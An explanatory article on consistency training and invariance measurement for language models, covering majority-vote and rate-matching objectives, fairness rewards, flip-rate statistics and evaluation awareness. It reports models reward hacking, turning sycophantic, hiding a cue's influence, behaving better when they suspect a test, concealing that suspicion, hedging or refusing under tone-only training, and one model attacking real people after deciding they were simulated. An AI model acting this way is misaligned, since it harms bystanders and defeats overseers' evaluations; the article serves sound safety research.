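Many questions have no answer a developer can look up, such as whether a user should put savings into a friend's startup or how warmly to describe a politician. The developer may still want the model's replies to agree across wordings, languages or users. Training then has to rely on the model's own outputs, and the developer has to decide what those outputs should agree on.

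A model trained only to agree with itself can learn to give the same answer to every question. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a medical model that answers yes/no questions about images. In its first training runs, the model was penalised only for answering paraphrases of a question differently. After one pass through the data, it answered "Yes" to everything, and its accuracy fell from 84% to about 50%. Adding a penalty for wrong answers fixed the problem, but that requires knowing the right answers.

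### Choosing a target

Suppose a model recommends an investment with probability 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 under five wordings. The table shows how often it would recommend the investment after being trained to match each target exactly, and how that changes if the developer adds a sixth wording with probability 0.1.

| Target | Five wordings | Six wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | 1.00 | No majority |
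| Mean rate | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Lowest rate | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Equal quality | Not determined | Not determined |

The model leans towards recommending the investment under three of the five wordings, so the majority target makes it recommend it every time. Under the mean target, it would advise against it slightly more often than not. Adding the sixth wording splits the vote three to three, so the developer's choice of wordings partly determines the advice.

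The lowest rate makes sense as a target for behaviour that is bad in every form. If a model helps with a dangerous request 2% of the time in English and 15% in Finnish, the target should be 2% or less. For useful behaviour, the same rule would train the model to perform as badly in every form as it does in its worst one.

Training for equal quality uses a separate model to score the replies and aims to make the scores match, without setting a rate. This suits long replies that should differ in content, such as criticisms of two different politicians.

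### Voting across wordings

Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, use the majority answer. The model answers each training question in several wordings. If more than half of the wordings produce the same answer, c*, that answer becomes the target for all of them. Otherwise, training skips the question. The main loss is

$$L_{\text{vote}} = -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} \log P_\theta(c^* \mid x_v),$$

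where V is the number of wordings and x_v is the question in wording v. A second loss takes the wordings that chose c* most confidently, averages their probabilities, and pulls the remaining wordings towards that average.

Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 11 datasets with 4 to 15 wordings each. They measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen wordings give the same answer, and performance with F1, a score out of 100 that accounts for both missed and false labels. On average, training raised agreement by 11.6 points and F1 by 8.9. The vote alone raised them by 11.7 and 8.4.

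An older method, swarm distillation, trains the model to move its predictions for all the wordings towards their mean. It raised F1 by only 1.4 points and lowered agreement by 0.4. This is weak evidence against the mean as a target, because the drop in agreement means the predictions didn't reach the mean.

The gains from voting depended on how often the majority was right. The table shows results on four of the datasets before and after training with both losses.

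| Task | F1 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Does one text follow from another? (ANLI R1) | 39.2 → 58.4 | 52.3 → 78.9 |
| Which ending fits the story? (StoryCloze) | 85.4 → 96.3 | 85.2 → 97.3 |
| What does the pronoun refer to? (WSC) | 42.4 → 41.7 | 74.3 → 75.2 |
| Does a word mean the same in two sentences? (WiC) | 11.5 → 10.0 | 85.0 → 87.0 |

On the last two tasks, training raised agreement slightly but lowered F1. The untrained model's majority answers were among the least reliable on these tasks. The improvements on the other tasks carried over to new tasks. When Hejabi and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, F1 rose in 74 of 80 combinations.

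All of these tasks have right answers, although the training didn't use them. Voting across wordings helps on these tasks because mistakes tend to vary between wordings, but there is no similar reason to trust the majority answer about whether to invest in a startup.

### When the majority is wrong

Training on a wrong majority answer can make a model more certain of its mistakes. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME25, a hard mathematics competition, using the model's most common sampled answer to each problem as the target. Almost none of these targets were correct. The share of replies giving the most common answer rose towards 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found a milder form of this problem with Qwen2.5-7B. Agreement among the model's answers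 rose faster than it did under training on correct answers, but accuracy did not rise to match. Both experiments took the vote over repeated replies to one prompt, but a vote over replies to different wordings of a prompt can fail in the same way.

*RESTRAIN* (2025) tries to limit the damage by treating every answer the model gives as a possible target, not only the most common one. It also gives less weight to questions on which the model's answers vary widely. This helps when the majority is narrow, but a wrong answer that the model gives 95% of the time would still dominate. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes further safeguards, such as taking targets from a slowly changing copy of the model or intervening when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. It notes that the reward in these methods still depends on the model's own answers.

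### Matching a rate

Rate Matching Consistency Training (RMCT), from Imran and colleagues, matches how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. The developer samples many replies to each form, and a classifier marks whether each reply shows the behaviour, such as recommending the investment. Each reply then gets the reward

$$r = -(p_x - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p_x),$$

where p_x is the share of replies to form x that show the behaviour, and T is 1 if this reply shows it and 0 if not. The target p_ref summarises the rates on a chosen set of reference forms, for example by their mean or minimum.

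For the wording with a recommendation rate of 0.8 and a target of 0.46, a reply that recommends the investment gets a reward of −0.34 × 0.2 = −0.068, and one that doesn't gets 0.34 × 0.8 = 0.272. Reinforcement learning therefore makes recommendations less common under this wording. Under a wording with a rate of 0.1, a recommendation gets 0.324 and any other reply gets −0.036, so recommendations become more common.

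For the judge that compares answers X and Y, the behaviour should be defined as "picks X", not "replies 'first'". For ratings, matching the mean is not enough, because a form that gets half 1s and half 5s has the same mean as one that gets all 3s. Imran and colleagues therefore suggest matching how often each rating occurs.

In principle, RMCT doesn't need a clean reference, because every form can be a reference and the target can be their mean. But Imran and colleagues tested it only with a clean reference, a question without the cue. Using every form as a reference would also require a small change to their formula, because it rewards only replies to forms that are not references and so would reward no replies at all.

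A target computed from the model's current rates can also drift, so all five wordings could end up agreeing perfectly at 0.2. Imran and colleagues describe an optional reward that pulls each reference form back towards the rate it had before training. If every form is a reference, however, this reward would keep the wordings at 0.8 and 0.1 apart. A developer could instead record the starting mean of 0.46 and use it as the target throughout training.

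In the tests with a clean reference, Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B to resist a cue that argued for a wrong answer. BCT, which trains the model to repeat its reply to the clean prompt, worked better than RMCT against that kind of cue, but on five other kinds RMCT matched BCT for Llama and beat it for GPT OSS. BCT also made both models mention the cue less often when it had changed their answer, which makes the cue's influence harder to spot. RMCT mostly avoided this because its reward depends only on the final answer. RMCT used 64 training questions but 16,384 replies, 128 for each of two prompts per question.

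RMCT lets the rest of the reply vary, which is a problem when the rest matters. For example, a model could recommend an investment equally often to men and women but sound much less sure to women. To prevent this, a developer would have to measure confidence as a second behaviour and match that too.

### Equal tone and equal help

Replies to political questions should agree on several qualities. If one user asks an AI system to criticize socialism and another asks it to criticize capitalism, the two replies should contain different arguments but be equally fair and useful. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) train for fairness and usefulness with two sets of about 500 prompts.

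Prompts in the first set ask the model to "tell me about" a topic. For each topic, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes one reply with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. A judge places the trained model's reply on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right) and also rates its helpfulness from 0 to 2. The reward is the product of two numbers:

| Helpfulness of the reply | Balanced (3) | Slight slant (2 or 4) | Strong slant (1 or 5) |
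|---|---|---|---|
| Useless (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evasive (1) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Helpful (2) | 12 | 6 | 3 |

The second set of prompts consists of questions about how good or bad a left-wing or right-wing position is. The judge scores replies to these only on helpfulness, and the reward ranges from −4 for a refusal to 2 for a direct and thoughtful reply.

Phan and colleagues report that training for equal tone alone pushes the model towards hedging and refusal, since equally empty replies count as balanced. Training for help alone pushes it towards uncritical advocacy of whatever position is named in the prompt. Existing models show a similar trade-off. Claude 3 Opus scored 48.6% for equal tone but only 24.4% for help, while Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 31.1% for equal tone and 82.9% for help. Adding Anthropic's instructions on even-handedness to Claude Opus 4.7 raised its tone score from 39.3% to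 50.8% but lowered its help score from 64.3% to 52.4%.

The combined training raised Qwen3-14B from 20.9% to 61.5% on tone and from 51.6% to 95.1% on help. GPT-5.5, which served as the judge in this test, scored 38.0% and 76.3%. The help score averages over single replies, so full help for one side and none for the other could score the same as partial help for both. A separate test compares the two sides directly, which makes it better evidence of equal treatment. Qwen3-14B rose from 82% to 98% on that test.

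The training pulls each reply towards a fixed standard, without comparing replies to opposing prompts. The replies become more alike because the standard is the same for both sides. For tone, the standard is the midpoint between two slanted examples, so its neutrality depends on those examples. When Phan and colleagues checked several models as possible writers of the examples, 97.6% of Gemini's pairs differed clearly enough to use, compared with 44.6% of GPT-5.5's. Even with good examples, the midpoint between left and right may not be the best-supported view.

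### Equal rewards for different users

Demir and colleagues compared four objectives for training counterfactual invariance to a user's race or sex, adding each one to ordinary training with a reward model.

Response Matching trains the model to give similar next-word probabilities under the two prompts. This penalises harmless differences, such as pronouns, and can miss important ones. When asked about the role of a male or female "change management executive", a model trained this way began both replies similarly but described only the woman as responsible for championing inclusion.

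Reward Symmetrization scores each reply under both prompts, after swapping words such as "she" and "he", and averages the two scores. It doesn't penalise a gap between them, so a reply that scores 10 for a man and 2 for a woman, averaging 6, beats one that scores 5 for both. In practice, this objective led to whole paragraphs of unrequested commentary about the user's identity.

Reward Expectation Matching penalises the squared difference between the average rewards of replies to men and replies to women. But a reward model's scores for different prompts don't share a common scale. If the reward model adds 2 points to every reply under the male prompt, equally good replies might average 8 for men and 6 for women, and training to close this gap would make the men's replies worse or the women's better.

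The fourth objective, Transformed Reward Expectation Matching, fixes this by scoring both sets of replies under the same prompt:

$$L = \tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2$$

Here x is the female prompt and x′ is the male one, y and y′ are the model's replies to them, r is the reward, and τ swaps the gendered words. In the example, both sets of replies average 6 under the female prompt and 8 under the male one, so both gaps are zero and training does not change the replies.

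Demir and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on pairs where identity should make no difference. Three language models then judged its replies for differences in advice, assumed ability and tone, and for unnecessary comments about identity. Ordinary training scored worst on all four measures, and the transformed objective scored best overall. The judges agreed only modestly more than chance would predict, so the averages are more reliable than any single rating. No objective fully prevented bias from growing during training. Doubling the weight of the transformed objective from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced bias further on one test but lowered the general quality of replies.

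Equal average rewards don't guarantee equal advice. If a model recommends investing to men and saving to women, and the reward model scores both replies 7, the loss is zero. Averages can also hide differences in reliability, because replies that score 10 half the time and 4 the other half have the same mean as replies that always score 7. Since τ only swaps listed words, it doesn't change names or subtler signs of identity.

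### Models with implanted faults

All of these methods can spread a fault that the model shows in most forms of an input. The 108 models that Africa and Mani trained to misbehave had four kinds of fault: reward hacking, sycophancy (here, agreeing with users' wrong answers), emergent misalignment (general bad behaviour after training on narrow data such as risky financial advice), and reliance on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews. The table shows the share of runs in which consistency training reduced each fault. It also gives the average change in percentage points for BCT and for ACT, which matches the model's activations to those on a clean prompt.

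| Fault | All seven methods | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | 100% (−55) | 95% (−49) |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | 95% (−17) | 95% (−18) |
| Misleading patterns | 50% | 30% (+10) | 70% (−13) |
| Sycophancy | 25% | 10% (+19) | 35% (+10) |

Africa and Mani prove a condition that predicts the direction for methods that sample several replies, score them and train on the best. Let

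$$\eta(s) = P(\text{the reply is misaligned} \mid \text{its score is } s).$$

Picking the highest-scoring reply increases misalignment if η rises with the score and reduces it if η falls. Suppose 40% of a model's replies are sycophantic and the method picks the best of three. If sycophantic replies always score higher than honest ones, the method picks a sycophantic reply unless all three are honest, so the sycophantic share of picked replies is 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%. If they always score lower, it picks one only when all three are sycophantic, so the share is 0.4³ ≈ 6%. If the score is unrelated to sycophancy, the share stays at 40%.

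The measured curves were mostly flat, so by this condition selection should have changed little, but the faults changed substantially. In tests on reward hacking, training on a single reply without selection often worked as well as training on the best of several. Africa and Mani conclude that most of the effect comes from fine-tuning on generated replies, whose overall mix differs from the model's usual output. In a control without scoring or selection, reward hacking fell by 7.1 points and sycophancy by only 0.7. Having the model revise its own drafts raised sycophancy by 7.8 points, so selection and revision may still matter for sycophancy.

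They also suggest that consistency training weakens erratic faults and strengthens stable ones. Sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of praise, while reward hacking took many forms. When two models of different sizes answered the same prompts, their replies differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This result fits the explanation, but it covers only two faults and compares replies from different models rather than replies to different forms of a prompt.

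Africa and Mani recommend removing stable faults before consistency training and testing for misbehaviour again afterwards. Their results give some support to the first recommendation. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in base Llama models but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions, which had already been trained on human feedback. The case for retesting is stronger. On a separate test of harmful requests, the average compliance score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

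### Correct hints lose influence too

Training a model to ignore a feature can also remove useful responses to it. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to ignore hints such as "I believe the answer is B". They compared BCT, ACT, RMCT and a method that matches attention patterns. The researchers then took questions that the models answered wrongly without a hint, and added a hint at either the right answer or another wrong one.

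The models followed both correct and wrong hints on more than half of these questions before training, and far less often afterwards. Depending on the method and model, the drop for correct hints was between 2 percentage points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones. This fits the training objectives, since a model that ignores every hint satisfies all of them. Also, about 80% of the hints in training were wrong.

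Every training hint came before the question, and the training didn't always work when the hint was placed elsewhere. When the hint came at the end of the prompt, ACT and the attention method removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong hints. The hint's position affected RMCT on Llama least. On Gemma, RMCT's results looked better than they were because the model had started answering D on 54% of questions that had no hint. A model that favours D will resist most hints at other letters even if it has learned nothing about hints.

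Gupta and colleagues tried to make BCT selective by changing its targets. One version shifted the targets towards the hinted answer, as if the hint had a fixed chance of being right. Another used the answer key, so that the model learned to accept a correct hint when its own answer was wrong. Both preserved more of the influence of correct hints, but also more of the influence of wrong ones. Placing the training hints at several positions made the models resist hints at the end of the prompt, but didn't help them distinguish right from wrong hints. It also halved the benefit for Llama when the hint came first.

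They consider it more promising to reward correct answers directly while making the hints right half the time, and they cite an experiment in which models trained this way still benefited from correct hints. This requires an answer key, but a developer without one can at least decide in advance which differences should remain. Demir and colleagues did this in a further experiment, matching rewards only on pairs where identity should make no difference and training normally on the rest. Replies that should depend on identity kept their quality, but the model trained with the transformed objective answered fewer questions correctly when the right answer was to treat two groups differently.

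## Measuring invariance without a baseline

Tests of whether training worked also lack a clean reference, so a tester can only compare the forms with one another. Which model looks most stable can depend on the measure used.

### What each measure misses

Suppose four models answer the same 100 questions in two orders. A model's flip rate is the share of questions whose answer changes between orders, and its agreement is the share whose answer stays the same. The difference between average rates is the model's accuracy in one order minus its accuracy in the other, and worst-form accuracy is the lower of those two accuracies. The fifth measure is the number of questions the model gets right in both orders.

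| Model | Accuracy, order 1 | Accuracy, order 2 | Difference | Flip rate | Worst form | Right in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Erratic | 80 | 80 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| Biased | 90 | 70 | 20 | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| Weak | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Erratic gets 20 questions right only in the first order and another 20 only in the second. These shifts cancel, so the difference between its average rates is 0, although 40% of its answers change. Imran and colleagues describe the extreme case, a model that switches towards a hinted answer on half its questions and away from it on the other half. The difference between its average rates is also 0, although its total switch rate is 1.

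Worst-form accuracy misses Erratic's instability too, because Erratic gets different questions wrong in each order. The metric also requires forms that correspond across questions. "Correct answer at A" means the same thing throughout a test, but the third paraphrase of one question is unrelated to the third paraphrase of the next.

The flip rate and agreement ignore whether answers are correct, so Weak gets a perfect score on both. The share of problems answered correctly in every form penalises both mistakes and instability, but doesn't separate them. Mistral Small 4 scored 0.848 on this measure for the number-format problems. A model that made the same mistakes in every form could get the same score, and only Mistral Small 4's 0.969 on the standard form shows that its mistakes varied between forms.

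With more than two forms, "flip rate" has several meanings. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) defines two, both relative to a base prompt: whether any variant changes the answer, and the share of variants that do. Suppose a model answers A, A, A and B in four orders. Under the first definition, the question counts as flipped. Under the second, its flip rate is 1/3 if the base is an order that gave A, and 1 if the base is the order that gave B. Comparing every pair of orders gives 3 disagreements out of 6, or 1/2, and doesn't require a base.

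The rate under the "any variant" definition also rises with the number of variants. If each variant independently changes an answer 5% of the time, at least one of 4 variants will change the answer to about 19% of questions, and at least one of 20 will change the answer to about 64%. Two such rates are comparable only if the testers used the same number of variants.

### Separating the effect of form from chance

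A model that samples its replies will change some answers even when the prompt stays the same. Suppose a judge picks X with probability p in one order and q in the other. Two independent replies, one from each order, disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two replies in the same order disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these repeat rates from the rate across orders leaves

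$$\big[p(1-q)+q(1-p)\big]-\big[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\big]=(p-q)^2.$$

The example judge has p = 0.9 and q = 0.3. Its flip rate across orders is 0.66, and its repeat rates are 0.18 and 0.42, which average 0.30. Subtracting that average gives a corrected rate of 0.36, the square of the 0.6 gap between p and q. A judge that tossed a coin would have a flip rate of 0.5 both across orders and on repeats, so its corrected rate would be zero. This is correct because its verdicts, though useless, don't depend on order. With more than two possible answers, the same subtraction gives half the sum of every answer's squared gap.

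Because the gaps are squared, opposite shifts add up instead of cancelling. But squaring also makes small gaps hard to detect. If order moves every question from 0.55 to 0.45, the corrected rate is only 0.01, while chance alone moves a flip rate measured on 1,000 questions by about 0.016. The difference between average rates is 10 percentage points, which is easy to detect with 1,000 questions. A tester therefore needs the difference between average rates to detect small shifts in a common direction, and the corrected rate to detect large shifts in opposite directions.

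The subtraction needs at least two replies to each form, but many studies collect only one. Imran and colleagues, for example, sampled one reply with the cue and one without, and they acknowledge that their switch rates reflect both the cue's influence and chance.

Repeats are still needed at temperature 0, where the model chooses the most probable word at every step. A hosted model processes many requests together, and the mix of requests affects how the computer rounds its sums, which can change a word and then everything after it. When *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reran its tests at this setting, only 12% to 58% of responses were identical, and between 1.0% and 4.3% of the verdicts on whether a model had refused a request changed.

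Every form should be repeated, because the repeat rate can differ between forms. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts under eight versions of the judging instructions, and ran every version at least twice at temperature 0. Repeating the default instructions changed the outcome (a win for either model, or a tie) on 21.2% of prompts. Repeating a verdict-only version, with no reasoning, changed it on 5.6%. The outcomes of these two versions differed from each other on 41.6% of prompts. Subtracting the average of the two repeat rates leaves 28.2 points, whereas subtracting only the default's rate would have left about 20, and subtracting only the verdict-only version's would have left 36.

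Models also differ in how much of their flip rate is chance. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) measured how often answers changed when the labelled examples in the prompt changed. New examples changed about 7% of answers for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-VL-235B, 3.4 to 4.5 times as many as rerunning the same prompt did. They changed 11% of answers for GPT-5.5 and 14% for GPT-5.4, but that was only 1.2 to 1.3 times as many as a rerun changed, so most of those flips were noise.

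Ratios like these can make a noisy model look robust. *ReJump* (2025) divides the spread of a score across three wordings by its spread across three reruns, and treats a value near 1 as a sign of robustness, but a model can get that value because its reruns vary so much. Three runs also give a poor estimate of any spread. A single rerun can mislead even if it is large. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) found that 5.37% of 4,116 results changed between two runs, but notes that a temporary server fault during one run would look the same as ordinary noise. Alternating the forms during testing at least spreads such faults evenly across them.

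### Paired tests

Since every form contains the same questions, a tester should compare the answers question by question. McNemar's test does this for two forms by ignoring the questions whose result stayed the same. If b questions go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, the test statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right in one order and 780 in the other, having lost 30 and gained 10. McNemar's statistic is the squared difference between losses and gains divided by their sum, which here is 20²/40 = 10. If order had no effect on accuracy, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and reach 10 less than 1% of the time. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would make the same gap look unremarkable (p ≈ 0.27).

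However, McNemar's test detects only net shifts. Biased lost 20 questions and gained none, so its statistic is 20. Erratic lost 20 and gained 20, so its statistic is 0.

*Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues, 2025) used McNemar's test to compare 24 models' answers on four versions of 108 logic questions about geometric figures. One version replaced words like "triangle" with invented ones, and another negated the question. Most of the differences were not significant, and the paper concluded that the models were generally invariant. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the test can't detect changes when as many answers go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Also, 108 questions are too few to detect small shifts, and most of the models scored about as well as guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

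A tester with repeated replies can test for shifts in either direction by shuffling the replies. A program randomly reassigns each question's replies to the two forms and recalculates the corrected flip rate, repeating this thousands of times. If the real rate is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, form affects the replies to at least some questions, even if average accuracy is the same for both forms.

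When a model's probabilities are available, a tester can compare them to catch changes too small to flip an answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-32B whether biographies described a professor or a nurse, then swapped the gendered words. The swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did. But changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average, a consistent bias that barely showed up in the flip rate.

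### Sensitivity to any edit

Repeated runs of the same input can show whether a change of form matters, but not whether the intended feature caused the effect. In Yang and colleagues' tests, changing the patient's gender in 919 medical questions flipped 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, and paraphrasing one sentence flipped 14.1%. In a second set of tests, on whether patients needed treatment, 14 of 24 effects of gender or writing style exceeded the variation between repeated runs, but 12 of those 14 did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase.

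The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit it is compared with. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of changed words from 5% to 60%, the flip rate on one question rose from 6% to 14%. Their comparison is cautious, because a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning raises the flip rate that the real edit has to exceed. The second set of tests used only 100 patient descriptions.

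If changing the patient's gender changes 15% of diagnoses, beyond the variation between repeated runs, the model is not invariant to gender, even if paraphrasing the input changes about as many. The model may be sensitive to rewording in general rather than specifically biased by gender. If so, training on gender swaps alone would miss most of the problem.

### Average scores and individual verdicts

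Averaging a benchmark over orders gives a fairer score than using one order, but it can hide instability, since Steady and Erratic both average 80.

Yorke's judge compared every pair of answers in both orders and averaged the verdicts. Three runs with the default instructions gave similar scores (52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100), but 105 outcomes changed between the first two runs, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the score by 0.18 points but changed 38.3% of outcomes. 26.4% of prompts had the same outcome in all 17 runs of the eight sets of instructions.

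These rates are probably higher than usual, because Yorke chose two models of nearly equal strength. A rerun changed 43.4% of outcomes when the default judge had called a tie, compared with about 5% when it had strongly preferred one answer.

How much this matters depends on the use. Someone comparing two models needs only the average, although even a one-point change can matter on a crowded leaderboard. GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 in the three default runs. A developer who trains on the individual verdicts gets a different set of labels each time. Yorke recommends reporting both the change in the average and the share of outcomes that changed, along with the same two figures for an unchanged rerun. For an unavoidable feature, that means reporting the average over forms, the flip rate between forms, and the repeat rate within each form.

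### Sampling wordings

Nobody can list every wording of a question, so a tester has to sample them and state where the sample came from. Real users' questions are the best source when they are available, because a paraphrasing program tends to produce certain kinds of wording. The tester can sort the questions into kinds, such as terse, leading, or long with background, then sample from each kind and weight the results by how common that kind is. Heavier rewording flips more answers, so a sample of light edits would make the model look more stable than it is.

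Reusing the same few wordings for every question also limits how precisely a test can measure average accuracy. Suppose a tester puts every question into the same five templates, and accuracy varies between templates with a standard deviation of 6 points. The average then has a standard error of at least 6/√5, or about 2.7 points, even with a million questions. Drawing fresh wordings for each question lets this error shrink as the number of questions grows. Shared templates are still useful for finding out which template lowers accuracy.

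If a model is tested on ten random wordings, it has a one in eleven chance of doing worse on an eleventh than on any of the ten. Its lowest score on the ten is therefore not a guaranteed minimum for other wordings.

Results on one kind of wording also don't always carry over to another. After Imran and colleagues trained GPT OSS 20B with BCT, it became more likely to stick with a wrong answer placed in its own earlier turn. This effect was large enough that the model's average over the five untrained kinds of cue showed no significant improvement. A tester can check for this by keeping whole kinds of wording out of training. Holding back random examples of a kind the model trained on wouldn't reveal the problem.

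### Signs that an input is a test

Every evaluation resembles a test to some degree, just as every list has some order. Testers can remove obvious signs of testing, such as a made-up company name, but can't guarantee that they have found them all. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that some signs may be unavoidable, because many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do in real use. A well-informed model could therefore reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

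Models often notice such signs without mentioning them. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed that it suspected one in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the blogger cheema (2026), discusses a newer method, in which Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during safety audits. In 43% of transcripts, a judge model concluded that treating the situation as a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, this doesn't show whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much.

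Measuring how a model responds to signs of testing requires changing those signs and comparing its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line identifying it as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one task. Adding an unrelated line of the same length instead would show how much of the drop comes from the line's meaning.

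*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a different pattern at OpenAI. It compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. A correct purpose moved the success rate in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. If some tests suggest their real purpose and others suggest a wrong one, these effects could cancel out in an average, as Erratic's did.

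One comparison between "test" and "not a test" isn't enough. It is better to give the model the same task at several levels of realism, for example with an explicit test label, with no label but an artificial setting, and with details copied from real use. The tester runs each version repeatedly and compares the rates of bad behaviour. If the rates are 2%, 5% and 12%, the model behaves worse as the task looks more real. The 12% is then a better guide to real use than the average of about 6%, though the true rate could be higher still. A developer could then train the model so that the rates match, for instance with RMCT, but pulling them all to the mean would make the model look safer on the most realistic version without showing how it behaves outside the test.

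A model trained this way may also become consistent only where developers check for consistency. It could learn to ignore a benchmark label but still react to an artificial file system, or it could learn to recognise the kind of task developers use for these comparisons. Leaving some signs of testing out of training, then checking whether the model reacts to them, helps to detect this, but the model might recognise those checks as tests too.

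Models can also be wrong about whether they are in a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes it is in a simulation, since it can believe the same thing when the people are real.

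Records of real use provide a comparison outside the test. The AI Security Institute used its own staff's coding sessions with Claude, and Hsu and Arnesen used production data. But such records exist only once a model is in use, and they contain few of the rare, high-stakes situations that safety tests are meant to cover.
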